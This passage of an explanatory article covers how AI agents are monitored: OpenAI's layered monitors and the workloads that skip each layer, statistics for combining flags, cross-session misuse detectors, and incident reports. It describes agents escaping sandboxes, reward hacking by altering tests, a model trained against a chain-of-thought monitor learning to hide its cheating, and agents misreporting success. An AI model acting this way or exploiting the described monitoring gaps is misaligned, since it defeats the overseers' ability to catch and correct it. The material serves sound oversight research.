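A second check can remove most false alarms. Suppose a reviewer goes through the 1,009 flags, keeps 90% of the real ones and dismisses 99% of the false ones. About 8 real flags and 10 false ones remain, so nearly half are real. The detection rate over the two stages falls to 81%. These figures hold only if the reviewer's mistakes are unrelated to the first monitor's. An authorised security test can look like an attack to both, and then the reviewer will dismiss far fewer false alarms. A list of scheduled tests would help more than another reading of the same transcript.

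OpenAI described a layered system of this sort on 29 October 2026. The system uses little computing power on most traffic and more on cases that look suspicious. The table is based on the accounts in NDTV Profit and Diario TI.

| Layer | What it does | What skips it |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Activation probes | Score the model's internal activity | Frontier reinforcement learning runs and internal Codex traffic |
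| 1. Reviewing model | Reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use | No monitored workload, as reported; Layer 0 decides which cases it sees elsewhere |
| 2. Investigating agent | Reads the agent's wider history and runs code to check evidence | Cases that Layer 1 does not flag |
| 3. Automated investigation | Compares the transcript with network logs, system data and earlier incidents | Workloads that OpenAI does not treat as sensitive |

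Engineers set the Layer 0 probes to catch as much as possible and accept the false alarms. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. This traffic skips Layer 0 for the most advanced models, as does OpenAI's internal Codex traffic. According to NDTV Profit, the reason is the probes' sensitivity. The reviewing model examines all of this traffic, whether or not it looks suspicious, at the end of each turn and whenever an agent summarises its earlier work to save space. OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes.

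The reviewing model receives the context that the agent had when it acted. That context shows what the agent had been told, so it is the right evidence for judging whether the agent was deceptive, but it is poor evidence of whether the information the agent received was true.

The investigating agent in Layer 2 can look further by finding out what an evaluation was for, reading transcripts from before the agent's last summary and reconstructing the order of events. OpenAI uses two kinds of investigator. Security investigators look for incidents that may require someone to intervene, such as an agent escaping from its sandbox, the isolated environment it is supposed to stay in. Alignment investigators look for behaviour that deserves study even if it poses no immediate danger, so a flag that security investigators consider a false alarm could still be a discovery for them.

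Layer 3 applies to internal Codex use, evaluations and reinforcement learning runs. It uses evidence from outside the conversation, so it can catch errors that earlier layers share with the agent. In the shop example, that evidence could be the courier's delivery record, which would show that the kettle arrived in October. Alignment reviewers also compare reports from different cases to find recurring patterns. For workloads that skip Layer 3, the security investigator in Layer 2 can alert staff directly.

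### What the random sample measures

OpenAI also sends Layer 1 a random 5% of the traffic that the probes do not flag. Without this sample, the company would see the probes' false alarms but not the failures they missed.

Suppose the probes examine a million actions and flag 10,000. The 5% sample of the remaining 990,000 contains 49,500 actions. If the later layers confirm two failures in the sample, the best estimate is that the probes missed 40 failures in all (2 ÷ 0.05). If those layers also confirm 60 failures among the flagged actions, the probes detected about 60 of 100 failures. OpenAI could then also estimate the base rate, at 100 failures per million actions.

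Two failures are too few for a precise estimate. Allowing for chance, the probes could plausibly have missed anywhere from about 5 failures to about 145, which would put their detection rate between 29% and 92%. Even a sample with no failures would be compatible with as many as 60 misses. An operator has to collect samples for a long time before the estimate is very useful, and by then the model may have changed.

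The sample also reveals only the failures that the later layers can recognise. If the reviewing model misses the same failures as the probes, the estimate will be too low. The reviewing model is itself the first layer on reinforcement learning and Codex traffic, and neither NDTV Profit nor Diario TI describes a random sample of the traffic it passes. Operators can estimate how many failures it misses by testing it on cases whose answers they already know. OpenAI tests its monitors on recorded incidents, simulated attacks and synthetic transcripts. According to Diario TI, monitors built on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more than those built on two sibling models, Terra and Luna, though OpenAI concedes that it had tuned the instructions for Sol. The company gave no detection rates.

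### How the system has worked so far

OpenAI says false alarms limit its use of round-the-clock alerts. In August 2026, it announced that the most severe alerts would reach staff at any hour, and that teams would have to pause the flagged activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. By late October, Diario TI reports, only alerts from frontier training could page staff at night. Alerts from other traffic reached staff during working hours, and those from internal Codex traffic did not page anyone. OpenAI is working on a safeguard that would pause the activity if nobody dismisses a critical alert within 30 minutes.

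The best evidence for the system is a live case from September, when a model found a way during a training run to reach the internet from an environment that OpenAI had meant to isolate. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*, the monitors flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later. OpenAI then paused the training of its most advanced models for 11 days. The breach was severe and occurred in the only kind of workload with alerts at all hours, so it is little evidence of how the system handles subtler failures elsewhere.

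Before the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI mostly monitored agents' reasoning during internal coding work. It ran no misalignment monitors on the cybersecurity evaluations where the incident began. The company now monitors every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, all internal Codex traffic, and most workloads of the models it considers more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking. This wider coverage probably matters more than the additional layers. In OpenAI's own replay of the July incident, the new system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped.

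Nobody outside OpenAI has published a test of the October system. METR and Redwood Research tested the version in use until 21 July, and OpenAI is still working on one of the fixes that followed. METR first reported that all the fixes were complete, then corrected this on 29 October.

Customers get a reduced version. It covers tool use by models above the threshold for critical cyber capability in OpenAI's safety framework, and it does not routinely send flagged cases to the company's human reviewers. The system can pause some conversations, and business customers can have alerts sent to their own security teams. According to OpenAI's developer guide, the system does not monitor requests through Chat Completions, one of the company's two main interfaces for text models. It does monitor requests through the other, the Responses API, but it can stop a conversation automatically only if the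 request uses a feature that lets OpenAI recognise later requests as part of the same conversation. Customers are responsible for much of the investigation that Layers 2 and 3 perform inside OpenAI.

### Training a model against its monitor

A company with a good monitor could also use it during training, lowering the model's reward whenever the monitor fires. The danger is that the model could avoid the penalty by misbehaving without producing the signs the monitor detects, instead of by no longer misbehaving.

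Suppose an agent earns one point for passing a set of software tests and loses one if the monitor fires. An honest solution earns 1 and an honest failure earns 0. Cheating with the plan written out also earns 0, because the penalty cancels the reward, but cheating without mentioning it earns 1. The penalty helps on tasks the agent can solve honestly, but on tasks it can't solve, only concealed cheating earns anything. Training makes whatever earns points more common, so the agent can learn to conceal its cheating without ever intending to deceive anyone.

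In experiments published in March 2025, OpenAI trained a model of about the same class as o1 or o3-mini on programming tasks in which it had to make every test pass. GPT-4o acted as the monitor. In ordinary training, the agent discovered two ways of cheating that worked in nearly every task, and the monitor's flags helped the team study them. The researchers then trained another agent with a lower reward whenever its chain of thought triggered the monitor. This agent cheated less than the first and solved more tasks honestly, but the monitor missed almost all of its remaining cheating. In one example, the agent's chain of thought discussed ordinary repairs to the program, and the agent then changed a test so that it would pass whether or not the program worked.

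The monitor in this second experiment read only the chain of thought. OpenAI notes that the agent could cheat in this way only because the monitor did not see its actions, and anyone who compared the reasoning with the altered test would have had a good chance of noticing. The experiment therefore does not show that training defeats every monitor, but it does show that a drop in flags is ambiguous. If flags fall by 80% after such training, the model may be misbehaving less, or the monitor may be catching a much smaller share of the misbehavior, and the number of flags is not enough to tell which.

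When a training sample triggers one of these monitors, OpenAI now leaves the reward unchanged and keeps the sample in training, according to NDTV Profit. Discarding the sample would create a milder version of the same pressure, because the only cheating the model learned from would be cheating that the monitor missed. The monitors also run separately from training, so training does not have to wait for an investigation.

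The drawback is that the model is still rewarded for misconduct. OpenAI's technical report describes this happening in training that contributed to the model behind the Hugging Face attack. Agents earned rewards for tasks they had completed by probing infrastructure outside their assignment, and such probing became more common over part of one training run. Engineers can fix the task so that the misconduct no longer works, as the 2025 team did when it patched the bugs behind both forms of cheating. This removes the reward for cheating without teaching the model to hide it, but someone has to find and fix each fault, and OpenAI says the scale of its training makes it hard to ensure that every task can be solved as intended.

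OpenAI also plans to make wider use of alignment reward models, which score behaviour during training to discourage unsafe actions. These scores do affect the reward, so they put indirect pressure on an agent's reasoning even if they cover only its actions. Scoring the reasoning too could recreate the problem of 2025.

Such pressure can also arise by accident, as when OpenAI found that it had graded some models' chains of thought during reinforcement learning. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* says that the evidence from OpenAI's investigation removed about 80% of the extra concern about deploying those models. It still gives a chance of perhaps 3% that the grading taught them to leave worrying matters, such as a goal of gaining power, out of their reasoning.

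Reasoning can become less readable even when monitors are kept out of the reward. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI found Astra substantially harder to monitor through its chain of thought than GPT-5.6. Diario TI adds that, according to OpenAI, advanced models including Astra have gained more control over what their reasoning reveals. These changes weaken the reviewing model in Layer 1 most, because it depends heavily on what the agent writes. Network logs do not depend on what the agent writes, but under the October design Layer 3 normally consults them only after an earlier layer has raised a flag.

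## How can steps that look harmless one by one be recognised as a harmful sequence?

The storage agent that deleted its company's only backup while tidying up broke no rule at any step. A monitor that judges each action alone may give each step a low risk score. The operator could combine the scores from the whole run, which takes little extra work but works only if harmful steps look at least slightly unusual. A reviewer who reads the steps together could notice the lost backup even if every step looks ordinary, but this takes far more computing power or staff time.

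### Rules for combining scores

Suppose the storage agent takes 20 actions in each run, and a monitor flags 1% of actions in harmless runs and 20% in runs that end in lost data. If one run in 10,000 is harmful, a million runs include 100 harmful ones.

The simplest rule is to score a run by its highest-scoring action. If the monitor flags actions instead of scoring them, the rule marks every run with at least one flag. This catches about 99 of the 100 harmful runs, but it also marks about 182,000 harmless ones, because the monitor can raise a false alarm on any of a run's 20 actions. The rule works well when a single step reveals the harm, as when an agent writes out a plan to cheat. But it ignores weaker evidence, so a run with ten actions scoring 0.4 ranks below a run with one action scoring 0.5.

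Adding up the scores uses all of those weaker ones, but the sum grows with the length of the run. A harmless run of 400 actions gets four flags on average, as many as a harmful run of 20. Dividing the sum by the number of actions corrects for length but hides short harmful episodes, because 20 harmful actions barely change an average over thousands.

An operator can instead count flags within a window, which can be a period of time or a fixed number of actions. A rule that marks runs with at least four flags in 20 actions would mark about 59 of the 100 harmful runs and only about 43 harmless ones. The window is hard to choose. If an agent takes one harmful step a week and the window covers a day, the count will rarely rise above one.

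The *likelihood ratio* compares how probable the whole record is in a harmful run and in a harmless one. A flag is 20 times as probable in a harmful run (0.20 ÷ 0.01). An action without a flag is about 0.81 times as probable (0.80 ÷ 0.99), so it counts slightly in the run's favour. For k flags in n actions, the ratio is

(0.20 ÷ 0.01)ᵏ × (0.80 ÷ 0.99)ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

Before anyone looks at the record, the odds that the run is harmful are 1 to 9,999. Four flags in 20 actions give a likelihood ratio of about 5,300. Multiplying the odds by this ratio raises the chance that the run is harmful to about 35%. One flagged action judged alone would raise it to about 0.2%.

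| Flags in 20 actions | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the run is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.003% |
| 2 | 8.6 | 0.09% |
| 3 | 214 | 2% |
| 4 | 5,300 | 35% |
| 5 | 131,000 | 93% |

If only one of a run's 20 actions is flagged, the run should be judged less likely to be harmful than it was at the start, because a harmful run would usually produce about four flags.

Calculating the ratio requires knowing how often the monitor flags harmful actions, which is hard to estimate from a handful of known cases. If the true rate were 2% instead of 20%, the same four flags would give a ratio of about 14 and a chance of about 0.14%.

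### Deciding before the run ends

An operator who waits for all 20 actions before judging them may find the backup already gone. The *sequential probability ratio test*, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, updates the likelihood ratio after every action and stops once the evidence is strong enough either way.

The arithmetic is easier with logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. In the storage example, each flag adds 3.0 to a running total and each action without a flag subtracts 0.21. A total above an upper limit raises an alarm, and a total below a lower limit clears the run. The operator sets both limits from the error rates it will accept. For a false alarm on at most about one harmless run in 10,000 and a miss on about 10% of harmful ones, the upper limit would be 9.1, the logarithm of 0.9 ÷ 0.0001, and the lower limit would be −2.3, the logarithm of 0.1 ÷ 0.9999.

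With these limits, the test raises an alarm if four of the first 17 actions are flagged, unless it has already cleared the run. It clears a run if none of the first 11 actions is flagged. On average, the test would need roughly 20 actions to decide on a harmful run and about 13 to decide on a harmless one.

Clearing a run early is risky because an agent can work normally for an hour before anything goes wrong. A variant called the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, never clears a run. It resets its total to zero whenever the total would become negative, so a long harmless history cannot offset a later burst of flags. However, because the monitoring never stops, any harmless run will produce a false alarm if it is long enough.

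### Why correlated flags mislead

All these calculations assume that flags are independent once we know whether a run is harmful, but flags often share a cause. Suppose one harmless run in 1,000 is an authorised move to a new storage system, in which the agent copies and deletes so much that the monitor flags 20% of its actions. The overall false positive rate rises only from 1% to 1.02%, so a test on single actions would hardly detect the difference. But most harmless runs with four flags are now authorised moves. The likelihood ratio for four flags in 20 actions falls from 5,300 to about 840, and the chance that the run is harmful falls from 35% to about 8%.

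Once the operator allows for authorised moves, further flags hardly help. No number of flags can raise the chance of harm above about 9%, because the operator cannot use them to tell a harmful run from an authorised one. Under the independence assumption, ten flags would make harm almost certain.

Flags can also repeat the same evidence. If a folder called "backup-final" triggers the monitor each time its name appears, four flags may be only slightly stronger evidence than one, and the chance of harm is again close to 0.2%.

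An operator can check for a harmful sequence by counting flags per run instead of per action. If flags were independent, about 43 in a million harmless runs would have four or more flags, or about 630 with the authorised moves. The operator can avoid assuming independence by setting the threshold from the counts in real harmless runs, but measuring such rare runs takes a lot of traffic, and the threshold will be wrong if the mix of work changes.

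### Reading the whole history

No rule for combining scores can detect a harmful sequence if every step scores zero. When an AI model is asked to click a button on a website, the click could be part of testing the site or part of a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. A single click looks the same in both cases. Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues use this example in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* to explain how Anthropic monitors computer use, a feature launched in October 2024 that lets the company's Claude models operate a computer.

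An interaction can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens (the word fragments that a language model processes). A model first summarises each interaction in a few hundred tokens, recording what the user wanted and any effects in the real world. Using another prompt, a model then summarises hundreds of these summaries together, usually all from one user. The resulting report describes the kinds of use, assesses possible harms, assigns a severity level and cites representative interactions. Staff use the severity level to decide which reports to read, and they check those reports against the cited interactions. For a click farm, the report would show thousands of identical clicks with no sign of testing.

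The model also has instructions to flag obvious harm that its list of known risks does not cover. According to Sumers and colleagues, it flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which the list did not specifically include. Apart from activity by known testers, the most harmful behaviour the team had found was a small amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces.

Anthropic staff compared summaries of single interactions with the originals. They rated 96% of the summaries accurate enough to judge harm and 98% complete enough. Small gaps matter more when a pattern depends on several interactions. If each summary independently has a 98% chance of being complete enough, all five summaries in a related set will be complete enough only about 90% of the time. The raters also judged one interaction at a time, and a detail that seems unimportant in a single interaction may be the one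 that connects it to the others.

There is less evidence about the reports on whole patterns of use. Sumers and colleagues found these reports highly reliable but give no detection rate. Reviewers read a report first and opened the underlying conversations if they agreed that it suggested a violation. This procedure is better for finding false alarms than for finding harm that a report missed.

A sequential monitor works during a conversation, whereas a summary comes afterwards. It rereads everything so far whenever a new message arrives. *Monitoring decomposition attacks in LLMs with lightweight sequential monitors* (Chen Yueh-Han et al., 2025) proposes lightweight monitors of this kind for harmful tasks that a user has split into innocuous parts. The reviewing model can assess how the parts fit together, so it does not need a separate score for each one.

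Monitoring an agent's current conversation works well if that conversation contains all the steps of the harmful sequence. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) tested such a monitor in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*. At modest false positive rates, it caught essentially every cyberattack that the team had split up within one conversation, but about 20% when the parts were spread over separate conversations and accounts.

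### Deciding what to carry forward

An account may hold hundreds of conversations, too many for a model to reread after every message. The monitor must therefore choose which pieces to keep, and the right choice depends on which ones later turn out to belong together.

In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) broke biology questions that safety-trained models refuse into smaller, innocuous-looking questions, and mixed these with parts of questions that models readily answer. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a monitor scores a randomly chosen harmful case above a randomly chosen harmless one, which is 0.5 for guessing. Llama Guard, a text classifier, had an AUC of 0.60 on single questions of this kind and 0.76 after training on similar examples.

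The team then built simulated users with between 10 and 400 past questions and judged each user as a whole. A rolling window of the most recent questions worked well when about half were harmful, but not when harmful questions were rare. The team instead kept the 30 questions with the highest suspicion scores, however old they were, and gave them to a model together. The AUC rose from 0.76 to 0.79 with the trained Llama Guard and from 0.71 to 0.86 with Llama-3-70B, a larger general model. The larger model was worse at judging single questions but improved much more when given them together, which suggests that recognising a pattern takes more reasoning than recognising a suspicious question.

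Even with this selection, many more of the flags were wrong when harmless questions greatly outnumbered harmful ones. The simulated users' questions were also drawn at random from pools. Real users ask follow-up questions in a logical order, which might help a monitor, but they also return to sensitive subjects for innocent reasons, which might mislead it.

Selecting by suspicion can also miss a piece that looks entirely innocent. *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) instead keeps a checklist for each account. Experts break each kind of attack into the components it requires. After each session, a model reads what the AI system produced and ticks any components it supplied. Ticks are permanent, so repeats and harmless sessions change nothing. The monitor flags an account once a set fraction of the components of any one attack are ticked.

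Isak and Dressman compared the checklist with two other methods on 336 scenarios. Every method used the same reviewing model.

| Method | What the reviewing model reads | Share of flags that were right | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Session by session | Each session alone | 96.2% | 44.6% |
| Compressed history | The 20 most suspicious messages from all sessions | 94.5% | 72.0% |
| Magnet | The AI system's outputs in each session, to update the checklist | About 95% | 75.0% |

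(The figure of about 95% follows from the detection rate and the combined score that they report.)

Looking across sessions raised the detection rate by about 30 percentage points. The checklist's advantage over the compressed history is much less certain. Isak and Dressman describe the set of 336 scenarios as balanced, which suggests that half were attacks. If so, the difference of three percentage points is only five attacks. Attacks make up a far smaller share of real traffic, so a much larger share of the flags would be false.

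The checklist is easier to audit than a single score because a reviewer can see which components led to a flag. But it can detect only attacks that experts have already broken down into components, and permanent ticks could flag some honest customers, such as a web developer who asks for a login page, an email template and hosting instructions for three unrelated clients over a few years. Letting ticks expire would help the developer but bring back the problem of choosing a time window.

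Both methods assume that the operator can connect all the activity to one user. Brown and colleagues (2026) instead group conversations from different accounts by similarity. An ordinary monitor first gives each request a suspicion score. Another model converts the conversation into numbers that represent its meaning, and the system assigns it to the group with the closest numbers. The system adds up the highest few suspicion scores in the group. If the sum passes a threshold, and enough earlier conversations also exceed a minimum score, a language model reads the most suspicious ones together and decides whether to allow the current request. A request that is suspicious enough by itself also triggers this review. The system adds almost no delay to about 99% of traffic.

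The team hid simulated cyberattacks among harmless conversations. With ten harmless conversations for every harmful one, the new system caught 81% to 87% of attacks while refusing something in 2.4% to 3.1% of harmless conversations. An ordinary monitor caught 75% at a similar false positive rate. With 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, the new system caught 65.8% and the ordinary monitor 55%, both at a false positive rate of 1.47%. At that rate, about 400 of every 27,200 harmless conversations would include a refusal. A real service would have far more harmless conversations for every harmful one.

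The grouping also makes correlated flags more likely. If 200 students on a security course submit the same exercise, their conversations will be grouped together and all look moderately suspicious. Their combined scores will pass the threshold, so the language model that reads the conversations has to recognise the exercise.

Six testers spent two months trying to defeat successive versions of the system. They exposed weaknesses that the team later reduced, but Brown and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that a determined attacker can still hide evidence. The exercise also showed that the system catches some ordinary jailbreaks, because people try variants of the same prompt in several sessions, even after changing accounts.

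### Failures that show in repetition or order

Some harmful sequences involve no attacker. For example, the research agents kept repeating their search about an Audre Lorde poem. Simple counts can be surprisingly informative about such failures.

In *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories*, Pathak, Kumar and colleagues (2025) collected traces from two systems at IBM Research, a stock market assistant and a research and writing assistant. They labelled a trace as anomalous if an agent or tool appeared more than once, if the path differed from the one an expert expected, or if a step reported an error. They then trained classifiers on 16 features of each trace, such as its length, duration and number of tools used. The best classifier was right about 98% of the time on the stock market traces and 95% on the others. Another method, which learned only from normal traces, reached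 96% and 90%, which makes it useful to an operator with plenty of normal traces and few labelled failures.

The features that mattered most were the numbers of tools, agents, steps and distinct steps, which all describe the path. This is partly because of how the traces were labelled. If any repeated call makes a trace anomalous, a classifier can get most labels right by comparing total steps with distinct steps. The rule is also stricter than most operators would want, because an agent often has a good reason to search twice.

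On the stock market test set, the best classifier missed 13 of 438 anomalies, and the method trained on normal traces missed the same 13 and three more. Pathak and colleagues found that the missed traces tended to be short, with a wrong step but no loop or error. Because their counts looked normal, a monitor would need to know which tools the request required, and in what order the agent should have used them, to recognise such failures.

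In *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals*, Pan, Shen and colleagues (2026) tried to recognise failing runs while they were still under way. They used 2,183 runs by five models carrying out tasks on websites. After each step, their monitor updates 31 measures of the run so far, including repeated actions, loops and errors, and a simple statistical model uses them to estimate the risk of failure.

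A run that fails at step 15 may have been sensible until step 9. If every step in that run is labelled as failing, a monitor trained on those labels learns to flag sensible early steps. Pan and colleagues therefore had a language model find the first serious error that the agent never corrected, and labelled only the steps from there onwards as failing. On 150 runs that people had also labelled, the model's choice was within one step of theirs 80% of the time.

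The monitor's AUC ranged from 0.68 to 0.85, depending on the model and the set of tasks. This was better than asking the agents how confident they were, which gave 0.54 to 0.69. In four of eight comparisons, the monitor also beat a method based on the probabilities a model assigns to its own words, though some companies do not disclose those probabilities. The monitor is accurate enough to use for choosing which runs to inspect first. At an AUC of 0.75, though, it would rate a randomly chosen healthy step as riskier than a randomly chosen failing one a quarter of the time.

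The team also asked the agent several times at each step what it intended to do, what action it would take and what it expected to happen, and treated inconsistent answers as a sign of trouble. Adding this measure improved the results for all five models on live websites, but not consistently on a set of simulated ones. It also requires several extra queries at every step, while the counts can be taken from the trace without any.

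### The 2025 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a group backed by the Chinese state. The operators disguised the purpose of the work and divided it into technical tasks that each looked legitimate on their own. According to the company, Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work.

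The sustained activity eventually triggered detection, though Anthropic does not specify which signal led to it. At its peak, the operation sent thousands of requests, at a rate of several per second. No person works that fast, so a count of requests in a short window would have stood out even if every request looked innocent. But many honest customers also run automated software at high speed, so the rate would have been a reason to investigate, not proof of an attack.

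Anthropic then took ten days to map the operation, banning accounts as it identified them. It confirmed that a handful of intrusions had succeeded, so detection came too late to prevent some of the harm. The company does not say how many false alarms there were or when the campaign began, so the delay before detection cannot be calculated. Anthropic says it has since improved its cyber classifiers and is working on earlier detection and on ways to investigate operations spread over many accounts. All of this comes from the company's own description.

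### *Raine v. OpenAI*

Recognising a pattern helps only if somebody acts on it. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. Tech Policy Press reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 messages for self-harm content, 181 of them with a confidence score above 50% and 23 with a score above 90%.

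The parents allege these flags led to no effective intervention. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* quotes their claim that OpenAI could have stopped dangerous conversations or sent messages to human reviewers, but never stopped the conversations with Adam. According to Courthouse News, the complaint describes his decline as a pattern that OpenAI's systems "tracked but never stopped". The complaint also says the last image he sent received a self-harm risk score of 0%.

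If these figures are right, some messages looked worrying on their own, and almost any way of combining the scores would have singled out the account. The maximum was above 90%, and both the sum and the count were high. The 377 flags were correlated, since they came from one person returning to one subject, so they amount to far fewer independent pieces of evidence. They could also have come from someone writing a novel about suicide. But an operator does not need near certainty before asking a trained person to read the history, because an unnecessary review does far less harm than a missed crisis. The alleged score of 0% on the final image shows how much an operator can miss by judging the latest message without the earlier ones.

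In a November 2025 court filing, OpenAI denied responsibility for Adam's death, calling it a tragedy and saying the full chat history shows that ChatGPT did not cause it. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said ChatGPT directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times. OpenAI also said he had told the chatbot that he had significant risk factors, including recurring suicidal thoughts, for several years before using it. Fortune (2025) reported that when the suit became public, the company said its recent GPT-5 update had made significant progress in avoiding emotional reliance.

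Both sides rely on totals, and it could be true both that ChatGPT suggested seeking help more than 100 times and that there were 377 flags and no human review. The totals do not show whether the suggestions came at the most dangerous moments, whether ChatGPT's next replies undermined them, or whether the flags became more frequent over time. Answering those questions would require the messages, scores and replies in order.

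## When do many separate reports show a common fault?

The online shop received 60 complaints about wrongly refused refunds in September and 90 in October. A new fault could explain the rise, but so could a sale that led to more refund requests. If customers made 200,000 requests in September and 300,000 in October, the complaint rate was 0.03% in both months. The shop can calculate this rate because it knows how many requests it handled, but a journalist or regulator who sees only the complaints usually can't.

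Some people also complain more readily than others. Suppose 10,000 customers use the shop's app and 10,000 telephone. The agent wrongly refuses refunds to 1% of the app users, and half of those refused complain, which makes 50 complaints. It wrongly refuses 3% of the callers, but only one in ten of those refused complains, which makes 30. Someone who relied on complaint counts would investigate the app first, although callers are three times as likely to be wrongly refused a refund.

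Dai and colleagues point out that not every problem is statistical. A single report that an agent has deleted a company's only backup justifies an investigation, regardless of how many other reports there are.

### Correcting for the monitor's mistakes

A monitor that examines every request avoids the problem of who complains, but it makes mistakes of its own. Suppose it flags 400 of the 200,000 requests in a month, or 0.2%. Some of these flags are false alarms, and the monitor has missed some wrong refusals. If the shop knows how often each mistake happens, it can correct for both:

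true rate = (flag rate − false positive rate) ÷ (detection rate − false positive rate).

With a false positive rate of 0.1% and a detection rate of 90%, the true rate of wrong refusals is 0.1 ÷ 89.9, or about 0.11%, so the agent made about 222 of them. The monitor caught 200 of these and raised 200 false alarms.

The correction also changes the size of a trend. If flags rise from 400 to 600 the next month, the flag rate rises by half, but the true rate doubles to 0.22%, because the number of false alarms stays the same and all 200 extra flags are real.

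The result depends heavily on the false positive rate, which is hard to measure. To estimate it, the shop might run the monitor on 10,000 requests that staff have confirmed as harmless. If the monitor flags ten of them, the best estimate is 0.1%, but because of sampling error the real rate could easily be anywhere from 0.05% to 0.18%. As the rate rises across that range, the estimated number of wrong refusals falls from about 340 to about 35. Staff would do better to check some of the month's flags by hand. If 50 out of 100 randomly chosen flags turn out to be real, about 160 to 240 of the 400 are probably real, and dividing by the detection rate gives between 180 and 270 wrong refusals. This method still needs the detection rate, but not the false positive rate.

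OpenAI published estimates of this kind in October 2025. It said that in a given week about 0.07% of ChatGPT's users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had around 800 million weekly users at the time, so the second figure implied about 1.2 million people. If OpenAI's classifier detected 90% of the people at risk and wrongly flagged 0.1% of other users, the true number would be about 445,000. If it missed half the people at risk and raised no false alarms, the true number would be 2.4 million. OpenAI warned that small differences in measurement could significantly change figures this low. The share also depends on whether the company counts users or messages. OpenAI found explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts in about 0.05% of messages. This is lower than the share of users because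 one person sends many messages and only a few may mention suicide.

False alarms matter less when failures are common. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) studied 8,600 real coding agent sessions for the research organisation Transluce. Agents seriously misrepresented their success in around 2% of sessions and seriously evaded monitoring in around 2%. In one session, an agent deleted a failing test, then told the user it had converted all the tests. If a monitor flags 2% of sessions and has a false positive rate of 0.1%, only about one flag in 20 is false. The choice of sessions is probably a larger source of error, because they came from a public dataset and from Transluce's own use of coding agents. Developers elsewhere may give their agents different work.

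Outsiders can also estimate rates from public conversations. Williams and colleagues had three OpenAI models write new replies in 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, and compared the rates of misbehaviour with those in ChatGPT. The estimates were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for estimates from OpenAI's recent private data. The WildChat estimates were right about which of two models would behave better about 64% of the time. An outsider could use this method to estimate roughly how common a failure is, but not to detect a 20% increase.

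### Watching for a change

Even with a good estimate of the rate, the shop has to decide when a rise is due to more than chance. Suppose staff normally confirm four refund errors a day, counting both wrong approvals and wrong refusals. A simple rule would be to raise an alarm on any day with more than ten errors. Chance alone would trigger that alarm about once a year. But if a fault doubled the average to eight errors a day, there would still be no alarm on most days.

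A cumulative sum chart, the CUSUM that an operator can use on a single run, also works on daily counts. Each day the shop updates a running total S:

S = max(0, S + x − k).

Here x is the day's count and k is an allowance between the normal count and the count the shop wants to detect. With an allowance of six, the total rises on days with more than six errors, falls on days with fewer, and never drops below zero. The shop raises an alarm when the total reaches a limit, in this case ten.

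| Day | Errors (x) | x − 6 | Total (S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | −3 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | −1 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | −2 | 0 |
| 4 | 7 | +1 | 1 |
| 5 | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 9 | +3 | 4 |
| 7 | 8 | +2 | 6 |
| 8 | 7 | +1 | 7 |
| 9 | 10 | +4 | 11 |

The chart raises an alarm on day 9, although no day had more than ten errors. It also raises fewer false alarms than the simple rule. If errors are independent and average four a day, its false alarms will be more than five years apart on average.

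The allowance determines which changes the chart can detect. If the average rises only from four to five, the total will usually keep falling back to zero, and months may pass before an alarm. An allowance of 4.5 would detect the change sooner, but the shop would need a higher limit to avoid false alarms. The shop must also adjust for traffic, or the chart will raise an alarm every December. Rao and colleagues found that validated methods for monitoring deployed AI are still at an early stage, so operators mostly have to choose these settings by their own judgement.

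The normal count is often easiest to take from the recent past. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues compared their simulated forecasts with the assumption that each kind of misbehaviour would stay as common as it had been under the previous model. The forecasts were closer for 11 of 20 kinds but no better overall. They were more accurate than the assumption where rates changed by at least half, which are the changes a monitor most needs to catch.

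### Checking again and again

The shop could instead use an ordinary significance test, which compares this month's error rate with the old one and has a 5% chance of a false alarm. That figure holds only for one test on a fixed amount of data. If staff repeat the test as data come in and stop at the first significant result, the chance of a false alarm rises to about 19% after ten evenly spaced checks and 37% after a hundred, and it approaches 100% as the checks continue.

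*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) uses tests that allow unlimited checking. One works like a betting game. Suppose 10% of the shop's customers are businesses, and the shop wants to know whether they send more than 15% of its complaints. An imaginary gambler starts with £1 and bets on each complaint. The gambler's money grows by 85% when a complaint comes from a business and shrinks by 15% when it comes from anyone else.

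If business customers send exactly 15% of complaints, the game is fair, because 0.15 × 1.85 + 0.85 × 0.85 = 1. In a fair game, the gambler has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching £20, however long the game goes on. The shop can therefore check the gambler's money after every complaint and raise an alarm if it reaches £20, and the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. If business customers instead send 40% of complaints, the money grows by about 16% per complaint on average and reaches £20 after about 20 complaints.

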